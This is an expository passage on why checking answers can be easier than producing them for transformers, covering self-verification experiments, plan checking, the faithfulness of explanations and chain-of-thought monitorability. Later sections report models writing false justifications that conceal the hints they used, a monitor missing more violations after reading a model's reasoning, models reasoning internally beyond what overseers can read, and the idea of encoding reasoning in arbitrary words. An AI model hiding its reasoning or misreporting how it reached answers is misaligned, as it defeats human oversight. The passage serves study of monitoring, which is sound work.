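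The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. The 34-point difference overstates the advantage of recognition because guessing would already get 50% on the yes-or-no questions. A better baseline is a model that recalls a score and compares it with the proposed one. It would accept the right score half the time and reject nearly every wrong one, for an average of about 75%. Recognition beats that baseline by about nine points, which partial memory could explain, since someone who remembers only that the home team won easily can reject many wrong scores.

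The two studies are compatible because Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers from outside. A model's own mistakes are the ones it rates most plausible.

### Self-checking in GPT-4 and later models

Some early experiments with self-checking went badly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose a solution, criticize it and try again, for up to 15 rounds. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, connected points must have different colors. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

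| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks GPT-4 | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

Self-checking made three of the four results worse. In graph coloring, the main problem was that GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so the system discarded them and continued until it ran out of rounds. GPT-4's criticisms mentioned edges that didn't exist. It judged about 72% of the proposed colorings correctly, but a checker that rejected every coloring would have judged about 76% correctly.

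Detailed feedback also made little difference. With a reliable program checking its answers, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the coloring problems when asked the same question up to 25 times without feedback.

Checking a coloring means comparing the colors at the two ends of every connection, which AC0 circuits can do. Stechly and colleagues argued that complexity theory should be largely irrelevant to models that work by approximate retrieval. The results show that a low-depth check can be hard for a trained model. The experiment did not vary the number of dependent steps, so it can't establish that depth never matters.

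Later reasoning models gain very little from checking their own answers a second time, partly because they already check their work while solving. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that the newer reasoning models were more useful for checking answers from other model families than for rechecking their own. As a crude measure of checking during solving, they searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

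Lu and colleagues measured "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This can overstate the benefit of trying again. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and always fails the others, and a checker accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Then 50 of the 75 accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points, but trying again would never solve another problem. In the paper's tests with up to ten attempts, however, pairs of models and checkers with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more.

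These results seem to conflict with the rising gap that Song and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to model generation, because the older model families they tested also gained more from self-checking. The two studies use different measures too. Song and colleagues' trend appeared only in the relative gap, while verifier gain is an absolute difference.

Gains were also larger for Sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics than for factual and specialist questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Gains were small for matrix multiplication too. There is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues say there isn't. To test whether AB = C, a checker can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. A model that recomputes the product instead doesn't benefit from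 this shortcut. There is no gap in depth for this task, because TC0 circuits can multiply matrices.

### Which plans can a transformer learn to check?

The failures on Sudoku and graph coloring raise the question of when training finds a shallow check that exists in principle. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) answers it for planning problems. A checker receives a starting state, a list of actions and a goal, and must decide whether each action is allowed when it is taken and whether the last one reaches the goal. The paper studies whether a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check longer ones.

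Sarrof and colleagues use C-RASP in their analysis, a small programming language for tasks that transformers can solve by counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add and compare the counts. Earlier work had shown that transformers tend to handle longer inputs correctly when a C-RASP program exists for the task, and tend to fail otherwise. Sarrof and colleagues extended the language to cover plans that mention more objects than any plan in training.

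What matters is how the checker can tell whether a fact, such as "the red ball is in the bag", is true at a given point:

| Type of planning domain | How to tell whether a fact is true | Can the checker generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free: actions only make facts true | See whether it was true at the start or any earlier action made it true | Yes |
| Well-formed: an action always changes every fact it affects | Count the actions that made it true and those that made it false | Yes |
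| Unrestricted STRIPS (the standard planning format): an action may have no effect | Find the last action that affected it | Not in some domains |
| Conditional effects: what an action does depends on the current state | May require the parity of the number of changes | Not in some domains |

Suppose the bag starts empty and the plan is "add red, add red, remove red". In the unrestricted version, the second "add" does nothing, so the bag ends up empty despite two additions and one removal. Only the last action matters. A well-formed version forbids adding a color already in the bag. Additions and removals then have to alternate, and subtracting the number of removals from the number of additions gives the right answer.

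To test the theory, the researchers trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. The network gave its verdict as a single token, without a chain of thought. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would score 50%. In the Colors domain, which is about balls in bags, and Heavy Grippers, in which a robot moves balls between rooms, the researchers also varied the number of objects and the length of the plan separately:

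| Test | Well-formed version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Colors, 100 actions, from 13 to 15 objects | 99.98% → 99.5% | STRIPS: 80.2% → 66.6% |
| Colors, 15 objects, from 141–160 to 181–200 actions | 99.9% → 99.3% | STRIPS: 67.1% → 63.5% |
| Heavy Grippers, 100 actions, from 81–100 to 121–140 objects | 100% → 100% | Delete-free: 99.5% → 96.2% |
| Heavy Grippers, 140 objects, from 140–159 to 180–199 actions | 100% → 98.1% | Delete-free: 100% → 90.1% |

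The third domain was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light on a 5-by-5 grid switches that light and its neighbors. With conditional effects, the networks stayed at chance even on plans as short as those in training. They were almost perfect at every length in the well-formed version, which has a different action for every combination of states of the affected lights, 512 in all. For example, an action might be "press the corner light, which is off, while one neighbor is on and the other is off". The plan therefore contains part of a trace, which made it easier to check.

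The two failures occurred on tasks that transformers, at least idealized ones, can solve with suitable weights. In the STRIPS version, a color is in the bag if some action added it and no later action removed it. That is a first-order condition, so AC0 circuits can test it, and a transformer with unique hard attention can look up the last relevant action. Lights Out with conditional effects requires parity, which is in TC0. Training produced a method that worked almost perfectly on the STRIPS version up to 100 actions but broke down beyond that, and it produced nothing better than guessing on Lights Out with conditional effects.

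The positive theorem also makes an idealized assumption, that training picks the simplest network that is right on every short input. Real training does not guarantee this, which may explain the drop to 90.1% for long delete-free plans. Still, many practical problems are of the favorable kind. Sarrof and colleagues examined ten domains from a 2023 planning competition and found that seven produce only well-formed problems. The study did not test whether the same networks could produce plans, so it measures how learnable checking is but not the gap between checking and producing.

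### The globality barrier

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proposed a more general measure of what a transformer can learn from scratch. Their main example is a graph whose 2n points form either one loop or two separate loops of n points each. The transformer has to decide whether two marked points are connected. Seeing only n − 1 of the connections gives no information about the answer, because those connections look the same in both cases.

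The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs, give usable information about the answer. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For the loops, the degree is at least n. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer, starting from random weights, can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the degree stays constant as the input grows.

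They proved the negative half for a variant of the task in which the points form either one loop or three, under technical assumptions about the network and its training. In experiments on the original version, training time rose steeply with n. A network with 10 million parameters failed to learn loops of seven points in 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. On random graphs, a network quickly passed 80% accuracy, apparently by using shortcuts such as counting each point's connections. High accuracy on a reasoning task is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the reasoning.

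Globality differs from circuit depth. TC0 circuits can easily compute the parity of a fixed half of the input bits, but no small group of bits gives any information about that parity, so the conjecture implies that a transformer can't efficiently learn it from scratch. Abbe and colleagues argue that space for intermediate tokens doesn't help unless training also includes useful intermediate steps. This fits the experiments by London and Kanade, whose networks learned parity only with intermediate targets.

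By the same measure, traces can make a check easier to learn as well as shallower. Suppose half of a set of cup traces are correct and the rest have one wrong line in a random place. Looking at a single line gives a little information, since a wrong line proves the whole trace wrong. In a trace of T lines, a given line is the wrong one in about 1/T of the incorrect traces. Because 1/T counts as usable information, the degree stays constant however long the trace is. Judging the bare answer "connected" in the loop task still requires at least n connections. Even for traces, though, the conjecture implies only that a network will do better than guessing.

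### What else could produce a gap?

A checker can improve results even if checking is no easier than solving. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, its errors are random, and two wrong answers to the same question match 10% of the time. It checks an answer by solving the problem again and accepts it only if the two results agree. Both attempts are right 36% of the time, and both are wrong but agree 1.6% of the time, so about 96% of accepted answers are correct, up from 60%. Majority voting relies on the same effect. Solving the problem again could account for much of the measured gap in mathematics, where a model can always rework the answer.

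The benefit of checking shrinks when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the generator, as this explanation predicts. Lu and colleagues found that the more closely two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's errors. Reasoning training made self-checking less useful and checking across model families more useful. Serial depth can't explain these results, because two networks with the same number of layers face the same limit whether or not they belong to the same family.

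The amount and kind of training data explain some results that serial depth does not, such as why models learn to recognize a fact before they can recall it, and why they fail at checking Sudoku but succeed at checking school mathematics. They also explain why further training could shrink the gap in the experiments by Song and colleagues and Feng and colleagues.

The answer format can also create a gap. Guessing on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, and a one-word answer leaves less room for mistakes than a long one. The effect can be even larger on unbalanced data. In the graph coloring test, rejecting every coloring would have beaten GPT-4. A fair comparison has to subtract the accuracy a model could reach by guessing, or by recalling the answer and comparing it with the proposed one.

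Serial depth remains the best explanation for why direct accuracy falls as problems need more steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought stays almost level. Most measurements of the generation–verification gap can't test this explanation, because they let the generator, and often the checker too, write out its reasoning. When both can write long chains, the theory still predicts only the gap between P and NP. The gains on Sudoku and 3-SAT fit that prediction, but the gains on school mathematics need another explanation.

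None of these experiments directly compares computing an answer, judging a proposed answer, and judging a complete trace. A direct test would give one network the same lists of cup instructions for all three tasks and allow a single forward pass for each. Half of the proposed final orders and traces would be wrong, and the scores would be corrected for guessing. If serial depth causes the gap, accuracy on the first two tasks should drop at about the same list length, while accuracy on the third should stay high on much longer lists. If training data or answer format causes it, accuracy should hold up better when the network judges a final order without a trace than when it computes one.

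## Can a written explanation check an answer given in one pass?

People often ask a language model for a quick answer and then ask it to explain. The model runs one forward pass per token, so a short answer gets one or a few passes, while an explanation can get a few hundred. While writing the explanation, the model can therefore solve the problem again by a longer method that would not have fit into the first pass.

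Suppose a 100-layer model reads a thousand instructions for rearranging cups and gives the final order in one pass. If then asked to explain, it can write out the order after every instruction. If the last line differs from the first answer, the written version usually deserves more trust. If they match, the first answer is probably right, but the thousand lines can't be a record of how the model found it, because the first pass had too few layers to work through the instructions one at a time. The model may have combined instructions in groups, used some partial shortcut, or guessed.

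### How a model added 36 and 59

A model's explanation can misdescribe how it reached its answer, even when the problem is easy. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, when it completes "36+59=" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

The units of a network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. The team therefore trained a substitute network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feedforward layers using "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 6. For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the strongest contributions as a graph. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to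 see what the arithmetic features respond to. They also tested their graphs by suppressing features in the original model and watching what changed.

For 36 + 59, two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the result, as features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other handled only the last digit. In that path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which works like an entry in a memorized table, activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Later features combined the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

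When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned its explanation from such texts. Its ability to add came instead from weight changes that improved its predictions, and training did not involve comparing its explanation with its calculation.

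These graphs are incomplete. They describe the substitute network and don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. The team estimates that the graphs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The addition result is among the clearer ones. The table entry for 6 and 9 also became active in text with no written sum, such as when the model had to predict a journal's publication year from its volume number.

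Limited depth doesn't explain why the model avoided carrying. A two-digit sum has only one carry from the units to the tens, which would easily fit into one pass. Carries form a long chain only in sums with long numbers, such as 99,999 + 1, and even then AC0 circuits can compute them all in parallel by testing, for each position, whether some lower position starts a carry and all the positions in between pass it on.

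The architecture doesn't prevent an accurate report either. While the model writes its explanation, it can attend to vectors from the pass that produced the answer. For example, the 50th layer at a later token can use what the first 49 layers computed at earlier tokens. Some record of the two paths is therefore available, but ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing it.

### What agreement is worth

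How well an explanation checks an answer depends on whether the answer influenced the explanation. In the previous section's example, a model solves each problem twice, independently. Its answers were right 60% of the time overall, but about 96% of the time when the second attempt confirmed them.

But a model that explains its own answer can see that answer as it writes. If in half of all cases it argues for the answer it already gave, whether or not it is correct, the 96% falls to about 70%. That is still better than 60%, but most of the benefit is lost.

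One remedy is to have the model solve the problem again without showing it the first answer. Another is to check the steps, which works even if the model wrote them to justify a conclusion it had already reached.

### Valid explanations and faithful ones

A judge that reads the explanation in a single pass can check all the written steps at the same time, but it must work out any omitted steps within its own layers. For 36 + 59, it must check that 6 + 9 is 15, that 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, and that a 9 followed by a 5 makes 95. All three are correct, so the explanation is valid, meaning that every step follows from the question and the steps before it.

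A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the answer. The account of carrying the 1 is valid but unfaithful. A chain of thought can also be faithful but invalid. For example, a model might write "6 + 9 = 14", rely on that line and answer 94. Its chain of thought would then help someone find the source of the error.

A more capable judge is no better at assessing faithfulness if it sees only the text. Two models could write the same answer and explanation, even if one model's explanation describes how it reached the answer and the other model produced its answer and explanation along two parallel paths. A judge that reads only their output must give both the same verdict, however many layers it has or however long it thinks. Telling the models apart takes other evidence, such as examining the network's internals or comparing how the models respond when someone changes the input.

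A valid explanation is enough for someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right. Faithfulness matters for predicting what the model will do next. Someone who believed Haiku's explanation would expect Haiku to be off by ten mainly in sums that involve a carry, but a poor estimate of size could cause the same mistake in any sum.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

The best-known test of faithfulness changes the input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions twice, once unchanged and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another was the answer hidden in what looked like the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers concluded that it had used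 the hint, after correcting for chance switches. They then looked for any mention of the hint in the chain of thought, which here came before the answer.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

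In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this almost every time, yet in most versions of the test they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

A strict validity check would catch those false justifications, because no valid argument leads to a wrong answer. It would miss a model that copied a correct answer from a hint and then constructed a sound argument for it. But a program can seldom test the steps in answers to law or medicine exam questions, so a judge often has to rely on whether an argument sounds right.

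A chain that doesn't mention a hint may still be faithful. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava presented work in July 2026 showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The 25% and 39% therefore measure how often models disclose one particular influence. They don't show that the remaining chains had no effect on the answers.

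Reading more of the reasoning can make a judge worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of a simulated security exercise. According to Exame, the judge missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or an explanation. AISI said that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would make one model's plausible excuse more convincing to another.

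### The argument that serial tasks need visible reasoning

Using a hint takes one lookup, so a model never needs to write the hint down first. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can accommodate, the model has to pass some results through written tokens, where people overseeing it can read them.

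The theorems support the first part of this, given conjectures such as TC0 ≠ P, but they don't guarantee that anyone can understand what a model writes. Five cups can be arranged in 120 orders, and a model could record each order as a different fruit word without losing information. Chains of thought are mostly readable because models learned to write them from human text, and that training could change.

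The argument also covers only the information that the serial calculation needs. A model solving a long problem has to write down enough to continue, but it can leave out why it chose one method over another, or any hint it had about the answer.

How much a transformer has to write depends on how many dependent steps it can compute in each pass. At five steps per pass, a thousand-step calculation takes at least 200 written tokens. At 20 steps per pass, 50 tokens might be enough, but a reader then sees only one in 20 intermediate results, and a one-pass judge has to fill in more steps between them.

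### What models now solve without writing

Researchers measure this capacity by asking models to answer immediately and noting how long people need for the problems the models solve. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a typical competition participant 3.5 minutes. That time had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, and Greenblatt considered the estimates reasonable but would have preferred measurements.

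Until then, models had improved faster when they could reason in writing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the time horizon without a chain of thought doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks where models could reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later progress came from written reasoning.

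GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, broke the slower trend. AISI's tests, published on 2 December, used mathematics problems that the model had to solve without written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had gone beyond an estimated six minutes or so. In the technical report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening faster than they had expected.

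*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of 37 benchmarks and gives a result in line with an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes. Before Astra, the researchers had expected the horizon to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra's exact horizon is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. It improved markedly on tasks that need several dependent steps, such as looking up one item to find out which item to look up next, which weakens the hope that such tasks would keep reasoning in the text.

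OpenAI's research suggests more than one cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also help. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and it falls as pretraining improves. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's 2026 models.

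The architectural change that attracted the most attention is recurrent depth, in which some layers run more than once before the model writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates it with a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network has the same depth as an ordinary eight-layer network. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

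### Why a fixed limit allows this growth

A factor of two in depth could be enough to take a model from six-minute problems to 40-minute ones, because minutes of human work are a poor measure of serial depth. For example, someone looking for the two-digit number that is twice the product of its digits needs seven and a half minutes to try all 90 candidates at five seconds each. A network can test them in parallel, with two multiplications and a comparison for each, and find 36. People work through cases one after another, so a problem can take them a long time even if it requires little serial depth.

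Kurtulush's tests of immediate answers suggest that models could also have made better use of the layers they already had. Better training can teach them to do so, and it can store more ready-made results in the weights, so that one lookup replaces several steps.

Running layers again may help more than the layer count suggests. Suppose a question asks where the author of a novel was born. If the network finds the author's name at layer 60, but the layers that store birthplaces come earlier, it has the name too late to look up the birthplace. Running the earlier layers again could let it do so. This could explain Astra's improvement on chains of lookups, but that has not been established.

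None of this conflicts with the theorems, which don't limit what a finite model can do on short questions. Even in the cup problem, multiplying neighbors in pairs takes only 20 rounds for a list of a million instructions. If each round took two layers, 40 layers would be enough for that list, and a 100-layer network with suitable weights would have enough depth to handle any list that fits into its context window without writing out any steps.

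Nobody knows a general way to shorten circuit evaluation in that way. If a circuit has 10,000 levels and each depends on the one before, a model with a few hundred layers has no known method of evaluating it in one pass. Korbak and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for calculations with no parallel shortcut, and you can't tell from how hard a problem is for people whether it has one. Understanding AI reports that Astra still writes a chain of thought for harder problems, but a shorter one.

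The argument would fail if a network could repeat its layers as often as a problem required, because its depth would no longer be fixed and it could do a long calculation entirely internally. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why this hadn't happened with Astra. Every extra loop uses computation that could have gone to writing more tokens, and models have already learned to reason in words from human text, while nobody has yet trained them to reason at any length without words. Such a model could still write an explanation afterwards, and a checker could still test whether the explanation was valid.
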